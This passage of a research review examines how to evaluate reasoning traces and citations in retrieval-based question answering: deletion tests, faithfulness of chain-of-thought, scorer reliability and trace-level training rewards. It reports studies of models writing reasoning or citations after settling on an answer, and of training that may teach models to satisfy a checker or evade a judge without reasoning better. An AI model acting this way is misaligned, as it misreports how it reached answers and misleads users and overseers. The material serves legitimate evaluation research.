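The change in passages is 1 minus the overlap of the two lists (shared passages divided by all passages on either list). With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, removing a passage, or replacing it with one on a related topic that did not support the answer, gave average divergence scores of 0.61 to 0.63. Part of this divergence is automatic. If a model lists P1 and P3, and researchers delete P1, the model can't list P1 again. The overlap is then at most 1/2, so the divergence is at least 0.25 even if nothing else changes. The model also writes the lists itself and may not report its use of the passages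 correctly.

### Deleting a document from a search

When researchers delete a document from a search agent's run, they have to replay the rest of the run, because the missing document can change what the agent searches for next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search returned a passage that names the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party, so a reader with only this passage could not answer the question. The agent used her name in its next query and found her party.

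Researchers ran an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Then they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the run from that point. The median effect was zero for the answer, the quality of the next query's results, and the number of turns.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues combined these three effects into one score and compared it with how much each document helped a reader who saw only that document. They call a document a bridge if deleting it made the run worse overall but the document didn't help the reader. By this definition, 35.7% of the documents were bridges. That figure probably overstates how often a document mattered. By the combined score, deleting a document helped slightly on average, so some of the bridges may come from runs that happened to go worse when replayed. The researchers also point out that the figure would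 be almost the same (35.6%) if the two measures were unrelated.

Their test of the mechanism is more convincing. They looked at names typical of the relevant documents in a search that also appeared in at least one gold document. These names turned up in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This dependence is easy to miss in a test that supplies all the passages at once, because the agent no longer needs P1 to find P2.

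### Changing the written trace

An answer can depend on the passages without depending on the steps the model writes. A model given P1, P2 and P3 might compute "Leeds" before it writes anything, then produce a trace that fits that answer. Deleting P2 could then change the answer, but changing step 2 of the trace would not. Conversely, the answer in trace A may depend on the written claim about Ellin's employer even though it doesn't depend on P2.

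To test for dependence on the trace, researchers change the trace and leave the passages alone. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four ways of doing this:

- cut the reasoning off early and ask for the answer
- insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there
- reword the reasoning
- replace the reasoning with dots

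They used a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with no documents. For the first two tests, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against where they changed the reasoning, and measured the area above that curve. An area of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Area, reasoning cut off | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without / with reasoning (%) |
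|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 / 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 / 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 / 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 / 96 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning on AQuA, but on ARC Easy they were almost the same whatever the reasoning contained. Answers that depended on the reasoning were not always more accurate for it, since reasoning barely improved accuracy on LogiQA and lowered it on HellaSwag. Using dots in place of reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain the gains from reasoning. Rewording the reasoning made little difference.

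On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. If this holds for multi-hop questions, a strong model may not need its trace to answer an easy two-hop question. The trace can still be accurate. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed is not necessarily unfaithful, although there is less reason to trust it.

Splitting a question into sub-questions seems to make the answer depend more on the trace. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that inserted errors changed the answer much more often with decomposition than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Most search agents work in a similar way, and their traces also determine what they retrieve. If someone changed "Hartwell Instruments" to "Corbel Glass" in step 2 of trace A, the model would probably search for the wrong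 company next.

In the inserted-mistake test, a model that notices the mistake and corrects it will give the original answer, so it looks as if it had ignored its reasoning. To address this, *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, distinguishes between models that openly correct an inserted error and models that silently return to the right answer, and counts only the silent correction as unfaithful. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that corrupts one step and removes all the later ones, so the model cannot repair the error in writing. But removing the later steps also removes correct information, so a changed answer may not be due to the corrupted step alone.

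### Citations added afterwards

A citation implies that a statement came from the cited source, but a model can add the citation after it has settled on the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. Abbas and colleagues take their distinction between correct and faithful citations from this paper. If a model draws on its training to state that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful. It would pass even a perfect check of whether the document supports the statement.

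To test for this, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a 2024 model trained for retrieval, answer questions with citations. They copied a few words from a cited statement into another document and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered document for the same statement, they took this as a sign of post-rationalization. The model did this in 12% of cases when the altered document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

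In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with an added control. They ran the model on the same documents without the copied words and subtracted the result. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. If any citation of the altered document counts, Qwen2.5-7B cited it 79% to 90% of the time. It cited the same document 100% of the time without the copied words, because the researchers had chosen documents that it cited. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the same statement, so this doesn't account for their 55%, but it shows how misleading a raw rate can be.

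For relevant but uncited documents, the control rate was practically zero. The copied words led to a citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on web pages. These rates are far below 57%, perhaps because the models and citation formats differed.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead of the Ledger article, which was still available.

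This case shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. To find out whether the answer came from memory, researchers would have to change the answer in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did.

Khan and Bhuyan also compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents trained from it by reinforcement learning. All the models received the same five passages and did not search. Search-R1 and ReSearch followed the copied words about as often as Qwen2.5-7B, and R-Search did so slightly more often. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely. The agents were rewarded for correct final answers, whichever passage they cited.

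## Where answer accuracy and chain measures disagree

On MC-Search, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found more of the gold evidence than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had a lower answer score. Some studies judge the answer and the trace together for each question, because averages like these don't show which correct answers to distrust. Here, a trace is "sound" if the evidence and earlier steps support every step, regardless of the model's final answer.

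| | Sound trace | Unsound trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Supported correct answer | Accidental correct answer (trace A) |
| Wrong answer | Failure after a sound trace (trace B) | Ordinary failure |

Trace B's place depends on that definition. If the submitted answer counts as one more step, trace B ends with an unsupported step and moves to the bottom right. The bottom-left cell is then almost empty, because sound steps from evidence that allows only one answer can't lead to a different one. Studies differ on whether they count the answer as a step, which affects how many "sound but wrong" cases they find.

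### An audit of 1,500 search traces

Chu and colleagues supplied the evidence with every question, so their counts leave out failed searches. Jeon and colleagues audited Search-R1, a 2025 agent that had to find its own evidence. They ran it with a keyword-based retriever on 500 questions from each of three datasets. People then classified every trace, guided by labels from a language model. "No error" meant that the reasoning was valid and grounded in the evidence.

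The first two rows below come from the paper. The rest are numbers of traces, calculated from its percentages.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (%) | 56.2 | 38.8 | 11.2 |
| Right answers with no step error (%) | 80.4 | 44.9 | 56.3 |
| Right answer, no step error | 226 | 87 | 31 |
| Right answer, step error | 55 | 107 | 25 |
| Wrong answer, trace close to correct | 46 | 28 | 33 |
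| Wrong answer, step error | 173 | 278 | 411 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, more than half of the right answers came from a flawed trace. Counting only right answers with an error-free trace would lower accuracy from 38.8% to 17.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 56.2% to 45.2% on HotpotQA, and from 11.2% to 6.2% on MuSiQue.

The MuSiQue share is much less certain than the other two because it rests on only about 56 right answers. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 68%, so the audit doesn't establish that right answers are more trustworthy on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultiHopQA. (31 of 56 is also 55.4%, not 56.3%, so the paper's breakdown may leave out one answer.)

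In the same counts, traces with at least one error still ended in a right answer 20% of the time on HotpotQA and 26% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 5% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue's designers filtered its questions to block shortcuts, and the low rate is consistent with the filter working, although the questions are also harder. These accidental right answers make up a large share of all right answers on MuSiQue mainly because this agent answered so few questions correctly.

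Every error-free trace in the audit ended in a right answer, partly because Jeon and colleagues put traces that were close to correct but failed at extracting the answer in a separate group. Those 107 traces are the closest to trace B and make up 11% of the wrong answers.

### Gaps behind right answers

*StepGap* reports a more extreme figure from a much smaller sample of 82 multi-hop questions. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, and used its own automatic checker to look for unsupported steps.

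| | Gap flagged | No gap flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 56 | 13 |

The paper takes the checker's flags on 12 of 13 right answers as a sign that many correct answers are not fully grounded in retrieved evidence. That may be true, but these figures are weak support for it. The checker flagged 92% of the right answers and 81% of the wrong ones, so its flags did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It flagged about 59% of all steps, and the traces averaged 2.2 steps, so the same number of flags placed at random would mark at least one step in about 85% of traces. People also found gaps in 59% of the steps, so the overall amount of flagging is realistic, but 12 of 13 is not a reliable estimate of how often correct answers lack full grounding.

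Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, call an answer spuriously correct if it is right but some of the evidence given for it is wrong. They cite their own 2024 study, which found this in 31% of instances on JEMHopQA, a Japanese multi-hop dataset. The 2025 paper reports this as a share of all instances, so the share among right answers must be higher.

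However, they use "wrong" to mean false rather than unsupported. They compare gold fact triples with evidence that the model writes from memory. Trace A would pass this test because all its claims are true, but Jeon and colleagues would probably count it as flawed because the claim about Ellin's employer has no source. The 31% therefore can't be compared with the figures for Search-R1.

### Spotting accidental answers from the model's confidence

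Gold triples aren't available for questions from real users, so Ishii and colleagues tested whether a model's own uncertainty can reveal a spuriously correct answer. They illustrate this with the question of whether a film by Quentin Tarantino or one by Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. The model dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980, but the gold triple gives 1951. Kurosawa is the correct answer with either date. The model's confidence is 0.8 in the answer but only 0.3 in the Kurosawa triple.

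Their most consistent method works like this:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, each time requesting evidence triples and an answer.
2. Keep the set of triples that appears most often.
3. Give each triple a confidence equal to the share of the ten responses that contain it.
4. Score the whole chain by its least certain triple, because one false triple is enough to break it.

The table shows how well different kinds of confidence identified spuriously correct answers, measured by the area under the ROC curve. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

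| Kind of confidence | Phi-4 | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence in a triple | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Confidence in the chain as a whole | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether its evidence is correct, perhaps because it can be sure of the answer for reasons unrelated to that evidence. Its confidence in each triple is a considerably better guide. Comparing triples with the whole chain is less fair, because the model stated its confidence in the chain as a number instead of answering ten times. But confidence in triples also worked better than confidence in answers when Ishii and colleagues used stated confidence for both.

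The method can't detect mistakes that the model makes every time. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 false triples with a confidence of 1. In 49% of them, the model got a number or date slightly wrong, such as 1873 for 1871, and in 38% it confused two similar names or entities. The method would also miss Trace A if the model consistently recalled who employed Ellin.

### Why a right answer can have a poor trace

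The model's memory is the most obvious cause of disagreement. In the audit of Search-R1, claims without evidence accounted for 11.3% of the right answers on HotpotQA, 21.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 31.0% on MuSiQue. When such a claim leads to the right answer, the model may well have remembered it correctly, as in trace A, although Jeon and colleagues describe these claims as fabricated.

Shortcuts probably explain much of the 2WikiMultiHopQA result. Reasoning from an irrelevant document was the most common flaw behind right answers there, at 29.9%. Many of the dataset's questions are comparisons, which a model can get right even with wrong dates. Deletion tests also suggest that shortcuts and memory are common. When Tao and colleagues tested right answers on MuSiQue, at most 27.4% depended on every hop.

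In other cases the reasoning is sound. The model may have found a valid chain that the annotators didn't record, as it had in 18.5% of the mismatched outputs that Meng and colleagues audited. Or the scorer may be too strict. *StepGap* describes a question about how many passengers the airline operating in Whitehorse, Yukon, handled in 2012. The retrieved text says that the terminal handled 294,000, which is the reference answer. A version of the checker that used only a language model labelled this a contradiction, because a terminal isn't an airline. The full checker accepted it, and the paper defends that verdict on the grounds that only one commercial airline used the terminal. The quoted sentence doesn't say this, so the strict verdict has some basis, and the question itself may be at fault.

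Comparison questions cause a more systematic problem for that checker. It tests each step against one passage at a time, so it can reject a correct conclusion that depends on two passages.

A low score alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but a second measurement often can:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A true claim has no supporting passage | Change the fact in the passages and see whether the answer changes with it |
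| Shortcut | The answer survives without a gold hop | Add a competing path that leads to a different answer |
| Valid alternative chain | Low hop alignment, high step support | Read the passages the model used |
| Strict scorer | The score changes with the scorer | Have people judge the step |

When a correct answer gets a low chain score, it is correct by accident only if the model relied on memory or a shortcut. The low score is a measurement error if the model followed a different valid chain or the scorer was too strict.

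### Why a wrong answer can have a good trace

A model may submit a different answer from the one it worked out, as in trace B. The local-global gap, which includes such cases, accounted for 27% of the wrong answers in the study by Chu and colleagues.

A model may also have all the evidence and fail to combine it correctly. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on 39,876 questions from a version of MuSiQue in which some questions lack necessary evidence and should be answered "I don't know". A language model classified 10,288 traces as using every piece of gold evidence, and 27.1% of those still ended in a wrong response. A measure of evidence recall would have given all 10,288 a perfect score.

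One example from HotpotQA asks which song on Coolio's greatest hits album samples a Stevie Wonder song. A model trained only on final answers found the article on the album and the one on "Gangsta's Paradise", which names the Stevie Wonder song it samples, but replied that it didn't know. It missed the small inference that the album collects songs from earlier records, including the record *Gangsta's Paradise*.

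Sometimes the reference answer or the scoring method is at fault. *StepGap* describes a model that answered "La Vida Alrededor was released earlier" and failed exact match because the reference was just the title. Another of its cases is harder to settle. Asked whether Heinrich Gerhard Kuhn and Elfie Pertramer were from the same country, a model found that Kuhn was a British physicist and Pertramer a German actress, and answered no. The reference answer is yes, because Kuhn was born in Germany. The checker marks the conclusion as lacking a link, but one could equally say that the question doesn't specify whether "from" refers to birth or nationality.

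A lenient scorer can also make a bad trace look good. In 13 cases where the *StepGap* checker missed a gap, the most common reason was that the evidence was less specific than the question (six cases). For example, a passage may give only a year when the question asks for a full date of birth. The checker accepts the step because the passage supports it, but the answer is still wrong.

### Training for better answers and better traces

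If producing a sound trace were nearly the same as answering correctly, training for one should improve the other. Several studies from 2026 test this with reinforcement learning. Typically, the model writes several responses to a question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but these studies add a reward for the trace.

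#### CRAFT

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with a method called CRAFT. The model doesn't search. It receives a fixed set of documents, some of them distractors, and writes a plan, a list of documents to cite, its reasoning and an answer. The reward is a weighted sum of four scores:

- format: 1 if every part is present and in order, otherwise 0
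- citations: 1 if the listed documents are exactly the gold ones, 0.5 for any other overlap, 0 for none
- answer: 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0
- judge: the share of four checks that the trace passes according to a language model

The judge checks that the reasoning follows the plan, that it cites only listed documents, that the cited documents support its claims, and that the answer follows from it. Trace B would fail the last check. For the evaluation, the same judge gives each trace one overall pass or fail, and "faithfulness" is the share that pass. These are the results for the 7B model, in per cent:

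| | MuSiQue: exact match / faithfulness | HotpotQA: exact match / faithfulness | 2WikiMultiHopQA: exact match / faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| Trained without the judge's reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

Answers and traces improved together on all three datasets. About nine tenths of the gain in faithfulness remained when the judge was not used in training (middle row). This makes it unlikely that the model merely learned to write traces that the judge scores highly, which was a risk because the judge both supplied part of the reward and graded the result.

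However, much of the gain may come from learning the template. Liu and colleagues also tried a shorter template with only reasoning and an answer. On MuSiQue, the untrained model passed 76.5% of the time with the short template and 58.5% with the long one. After full training, it passed 83.2% of the time with the short template and 83.9% with the long one. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the judge has fewer things to check in a short trace, but most of the long template's 25-point gain could come from the model learning to do in that format what it could already do in a simpler one.

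The short template also allows a cleaner test of answer-based training, because it has no citations to reward. Without the judge, the model is rewarded only for format and answer. The changes were:

| | Exact match (points) | Faithfulness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | +7.8 | +5.2 |
| HotpotQA | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +12.8 | +4.6 |

Training for answers improved the traces somewhat, but less than it improved the answers, and the traces did not improve on HotpotQA. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked examples instead of using rewards, exact match rose and faithfulness fell in three of the twelve combinations of template and dataset.

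#### FaithRL

Gui and colleagues built a reward that discourages guessing. Let x₀ be the share of questions that the untrained model gets right, and y₀ the share it gets wrong, not counting needless refusals. A response then earns:

- +y₀ if it is right, which includes declining when the evidence is missing
- 0 if it declines a question that it could have answered
- −x₀ if it is wrong

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B got 59.2% of the MuSiQue questions right and 16.3% wrong. With those figures, a right answer scores 0.163 and a wrong one scores −0.592. On an answerable question, guessing has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163), or 78%.

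In a second component, a language model checks whether each step uses only gold evidence. For responses that scored above average, training reinforces only the steps that pass this check, and for those that scored below average, it discourages only the steps that fail.

For half of the questions in the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA tests, Gui and colleagues removed a gold document so that the right response was to decline. MuSiQue already came in such a version. Their headline accuracy counts these refusals as correct. The table separates out the answerable questions, averaging the three datasets for Qwen2.5-7B:

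| Reward | Right, all questions (%) | Right, answerable questions (%) | Wrong, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.8 | 78.2 | 14.4 |
| Answer, with step check | 77.8 | 71.3 | 12.0 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 79.8 | 68.6 | 8.8 |
| Both (FaithRL) | 82.4 | 70.7 | 7.3 |

FaithRL halved the wrong answers and kept overall accuracy about the same, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 7.5 points lower than with answer-only training. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on these questions was also lower on every dataset. That may be a good trade, since refusing to answer is often better than confidently giving a wrong answer, but it isn't the same as improving the traces without losing correct answers.

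Adding the step check to the answer-only reward lowered overall accuracy by 5.0 points, but adding it to the penalty for wrong answers raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

The share of steps supported by gold evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during FaithRL training, while answer-only training brought no meaningful improvement. FaithRL rewards supported steps, so a rise was to be expected. But in a separate count in the appendix, the share of MuSiQue traces that the judge considered strictly faithful throughout fell from 36.0% before training to 25.6% after it, although the share that used all the gold evidence rose from 25.8% to 38.6%. The results may conflict because the criterion for a faithful trace differs from the one for a supported step.

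The results on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems not used in the training, are more persuasive. FaithRL answered 86.9% of the problems correctly, compared with 72.3% for answer-only training. A language model checked the steps against the reference solutions and accepted 74.1% of FaithRL's steps and 67.5% of those from answer-only training. FaithRL therefore did better on both measures, though these problems don't involve combining documents.

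#### PRO-Step

*PRO-Step* rewards steps in a search agent. Its researchers trained a model to label each step good or bad, then let the agent explore several continuations from each point in a search. A step's value is:

value = average answer F1 of the continuations, reduced for longer ones + 0.3 × (1 if the step is good, otherwise 0)

The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, then learned to prefer the higher-valued of two alternative steps. Exact match averaged 34.5% over five datasets with the step labels and 32.7% without them. On MuSiQue the difference was only 0.2 points.

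The 1.8-point gain at a weight of 0.3 is sensitive to the choice of weight. With a weight of 0.5, average exact match was 31.4%, worse than with no step labels, and with a weight of 1 it was 33.4%. If the labels reliably improved the answers, accuracy should vary more smoothly with the weight, so part of the gain may be chance.

The paper argues that step labels penalize flawed searches that happen to end in a right answer, but its selection of training pairs weakens this penalty. The researchers kept a pair only if the preferred step led to an answer that was better by at least 0.2 F1. They therefore dropped pairs in which a sound step and a flawed one led to equally good answers, though these pairs would teach a model to avoid accidental answers. The model that produced the original step labels had also seen the reference answer, so its labels weren't fully independent of answer accuracy.

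The main experiments measure success by answers, including on questions where the search missed the gold passage at first and found it later. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, PRO-Step answered 52.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 47.4% for Search-R1, but on MuSiQue the two were nearly tied (38.5% and 38.4%). These percentages give some indication of how well each agent recovers from a bad search, but they are still answer scores, and the two agents recovered on different sets of questions.

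Among several attempts at the same question, those with better steps are more often right, even though many right answers have bad steps. A majority vote over 128 sampled traces per HotpotQA question gave an answer F1 of 54.6. Weighting each vote by the trace's lowest step score raised it to 59.5.

#### What was rewarded and what was measured

*StepGap* also tested its checker as a training reward. A step without a gap earns 0.20, a right answer earns 1, and the model gets a bonus for repairing a gap, for instance by searching again. With Qwen2.5-7B, average exact match rose from 32.1% to 35.4% over three training runs. With Llama-3.1-8B and the same settings, it fell from 28.1% to 25.4%. The researchers had tuned the size of the rewards on Qwen, so the method may need retuning for each model. Retrieved quotes supported 71.5% of the answer claims, up from 38.2% with a simpler reward based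 only on whether a step had a gap. The paper gives 0% for training without any step reward, which looks more like a missing measurement than a real result.

| Method | Effect of the step reward on accuracy (points) | Chain measure reported | Was that measure rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | +1.6 to +2.0 | Traces that pass the judge | Closely related: the same judge, but a separate overall verdict |
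| FaithRL | −5.0 or +2.6, depending on the answer reward | Steps supported by gold evidence | Yes |
| PRO-Step | +1.8 | Answer scores after a failed search | No, but it isn't a chain measure |
| StepGap | +3.3 with Qwen, −2.7 with Llama | Answer claims supported by a quote | Indirectly: the researchers tuned the reward to raise it |

Rewarding the trace has small effects on accuracy, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. Chain scores improve much more, but the largest gains are on measures that the training targeted, and a model can learn to satisfy a checker without reasoning better.

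A fairer test would use a chain measure that was not part of the training. FaithRL nearly meets this standard with its missing-document questions, which test whether the model still answers when part of the chain is gone. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B correctly declined 92.4% of these questions after FaithRL and 81.6% after answer-only training. But both versions were trained to decline similar questions from MuSiQue, and the reward treated a correct refusal as a right answer.

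Feedback on the trace can also help without any training. After each step, Jeon and colleagues used GraphRail to compare the facts a question requires with the retrieved evidence and the agent's claims, then told the agent what was missing or unsupported. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, this feedback raised Search-R1's exact match from 38.8% to 46.4% but lowered ReAct's from 42.8% to 41.0%. Jeon and colleagues suggest that ReAct's rigid format makes the feedback hard to act on, because the feedback appears among the retrieved text and the agent has to turn it into a command.

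## How reliable the scorers are

Every chain measure requires deciding whether a step matches a hop, repeats another step or has support. Researchers use string matching, an entailment model, a language model or human judges to do this. All four make mistakes, and these can be larger than the differences between the systems being tested.

### Four kinds of scorer

String matching takes little compute, but it compares only wording. Chu and colleagues tried a matcher that accepts an answer if either the answer or the reference contains the other. It treated "East Germany" and "GDR" as different answers, but "Latin" and "Medieval Latin" as the same. It scored their untrained models at 74.7% accuracy, while a language model that judged meaning scored them at 79.8%. Matching is even riskier for evidence. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) calls similar wording a noisy proxy for having retrieved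 the evidence, as P4's resemblance to P2 showed earlier.

An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. *StepGap* uses one only after a language model has checked that the retrieved passage is about the right entity and picked out a quote. The claim in step 2 of trace A never reaches the entailment model, so the result depends on the language model's entity check. If the language model recognizes that P4 describes a botanist, the checker reports irrelevant evidence. If the language model treats the two Ellins as one person, it will find no quote about an employer, and the checker's rules label a search step without a quote as having no gap.

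The instructions given to language-model judges vary a lot. The prompt for *PRO-Step* makes "bad" the default label for a step. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) has its judge sort the steps leading to correct answers into useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error, but doesn't delete steps to test whether they mattered. *PiCA* (2026) shows its judge the gold sub-questions and their answers, and has it mark each search plus or minus. For some traces, apparently those with wrong answers, the prompt adds that at least one step must contain a flaw. Trace B has three good searches and goes wrong only after the last one, so the judge would have to give a good search a minus.

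### How far people agree

Two annotators who mark nearly every step as sound will often agree by chance, so studies also report chance-corrected agreement, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Before a third person settled their disagreements, pairs of annotators in the study by Chu and colleagues agreed as follows:

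| Judgement | Raw agreement (%) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is the step sound? | 95.1 | 0.726 |
| Does the trace pursue the question? | 97.1 | 0.739 |
| Does the trace establish the submitted answer? | 97.7 | 0.797 |
| Is the answer correct? | 99.7 | 0.990 |

For step soundness, 90% of the labels were "sound", so chance agreement is about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Agreement corrected for chance is (0.951 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.73. When one annotator called a step unsound, the other agreed only about 75% of the time. The two annotators in *StepGap* agreed about as well, with a kappa of 0.704.

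Small disagreements about steps add up over a trace. In the study by Chu and colleagues, 823 responses (31.7%) needed adjudication. Annotators disagreed about whether a step was sound in 595 of these, and about whether the answer was correct in only 8. Before adjudication, the trace was locally sound according to 74.5% of the annotations. Afterwards, 79.3% of the traces were rated locally sound, so the adjudicator seems to have decided most disputes in the model's favor. With a single annotator per response, the study would probably have reported a figure about 5 points lower.

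Annotators can rarely disagree and still get a low score once agreement is corrected for chance. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a legal reasoning step was present, but their kappa was 0.14. Nearly all their labels fell into the same category, so they would have agreed almost as often by chance.

Agreement also depends on the definitions. Yadav and colleagues needed three attempts to define their categories of reasoning error:

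1. They began with four loose labels: effective, underthinking, overthinking and faulty. Annotators couldn't reliably tell concise reasoning from underthinking, and there was no formal definition of a hop.
2. They then defined ten categories by the number of hops, whether the hops were correct and whether the answer was right. Some of these overlapped, and annotators struggled to separate shortcuts from flawed logic.
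3. Finally, they settled on the rule described earlier, which counts one hop for each different document. Agreement was highest with this version.

The final rule is easier to apply, but agreement doesn't show that it is the best way to count hops. A model that takes two dependent facts from one article makes only one hop under this rule, although many people would count two.

### Language models as judges

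Yadav and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, assign these categories. It listed the hops in each trace and then classified the trace, and the whole process was about twenty times as fast as when people did it. Its label matched the human one for 46.6% to 92.6% of traces, depending on the dataset and on which model wrote the traces. Averaged over the six models that wrote traces, agreement was 85% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 70% on HotpotQA and 65% on MuSiQue.

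The agreement figure for 2WikiMultiHopQA is weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than it looks. For most models, about 80% of the traces there had the right number of hops, all correct, so a judge that always chose this category would have scored about 80%. On MuSiQue, agreement was 46.6% for traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 78.3% for those from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, so a comparison of the two models based on this judge would partly reflect how accurately it classifies each model's traces.

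A judge can be less accurate than labelling every step correct. In *LUCID* (2026), which is not specifically about multi-hop questions, experts labelled 91.2% of the reasoning steps correct, so doing so for every step would be 91.2% accurate. GPT-5-mini was 76.6% accurate. It called about 83% of steps correct, whether or not the experts had. Adding retrieved examples to its prompt lowered its accuracy to 55.0%.

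The choice of score can hide this failure. A version of the *StepGap* checker that used GPT-5-mini throughout flagged about 95% of steps and separated good from bad no better than chance. But it reached 91.4 on a question-level F1 that counts a success whenever the checker flags any step behind a wrong answer. Since 84% of the answers were wrong, flagging every step would give 2 × 0.84 / (1 + 0.84) = 0.91, or about 91 on the same scale. The paper calls this a trap and recommends step-level F1 together with balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of flawed and sound steps that a checker labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is essential because flagging every step also gives a high step-level F1. With gaps in 59% of the steps, that F1 would be about 74, higher than the 72.0 scored by the paper's own checker.

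Stronger judges from 2026 do much better, at least on some traces. Chu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol twice against human labels for local soundness, first on responses from their three untrained models and then on responses from models they had fine-tuned. The first column's figures for missed and wrongly flagged traces are calculated from the paper's rates.

| | Untrained models | Fine-tuned models |
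|---|---|---|
| Traces | 2,598 | 360 |
| Unsound traces, according to people | 539 | 35 |
| Unsound traces the judge missed | 7 | 14 |
| Sound traces the judge flagged | 63 | 1 |
| Raw agreement (%) | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.921 | 0.715 |

The judge missed about 1% of the unsound traces in the first test and 40% in the second. The second sample is small, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also helped to make the training data, so the fine-tuned models may have learned to make mistakes it misses. Raw agreement barely reflects the higher miss rate because most traces in the second test were sound. Fine-tuning the models also shifted the judge's errors from too strict to too lenient.

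The judge detected failures better at higher reasoning effort. On the untrained models' responses, its average F1 for detecting failures across five kinds of judgement was 0.897 at low effort, 0.902 at medium and 0.962 at high.

Other tests of recent judges are encouraging but less similar to scoring multi-hop traces. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026), a Claude model agreed with a person 94.6% of the time on whether the reasoning behind an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.89. Many of the disagreements were over correct answers with an unsupported shortcut or an incomplete justification, the cases that matter most for finding answers that are correct by accident. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 94.1% of claims and with another on 82.4%, so measured agreement depends on the annotator. In *AuthTrace* (2026),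 people accepted 91.2% of a judge's decisions on evidence recall and 88.4% of those on precision, but they were reviewing decisions the judge had already made, which may have raised agreement.

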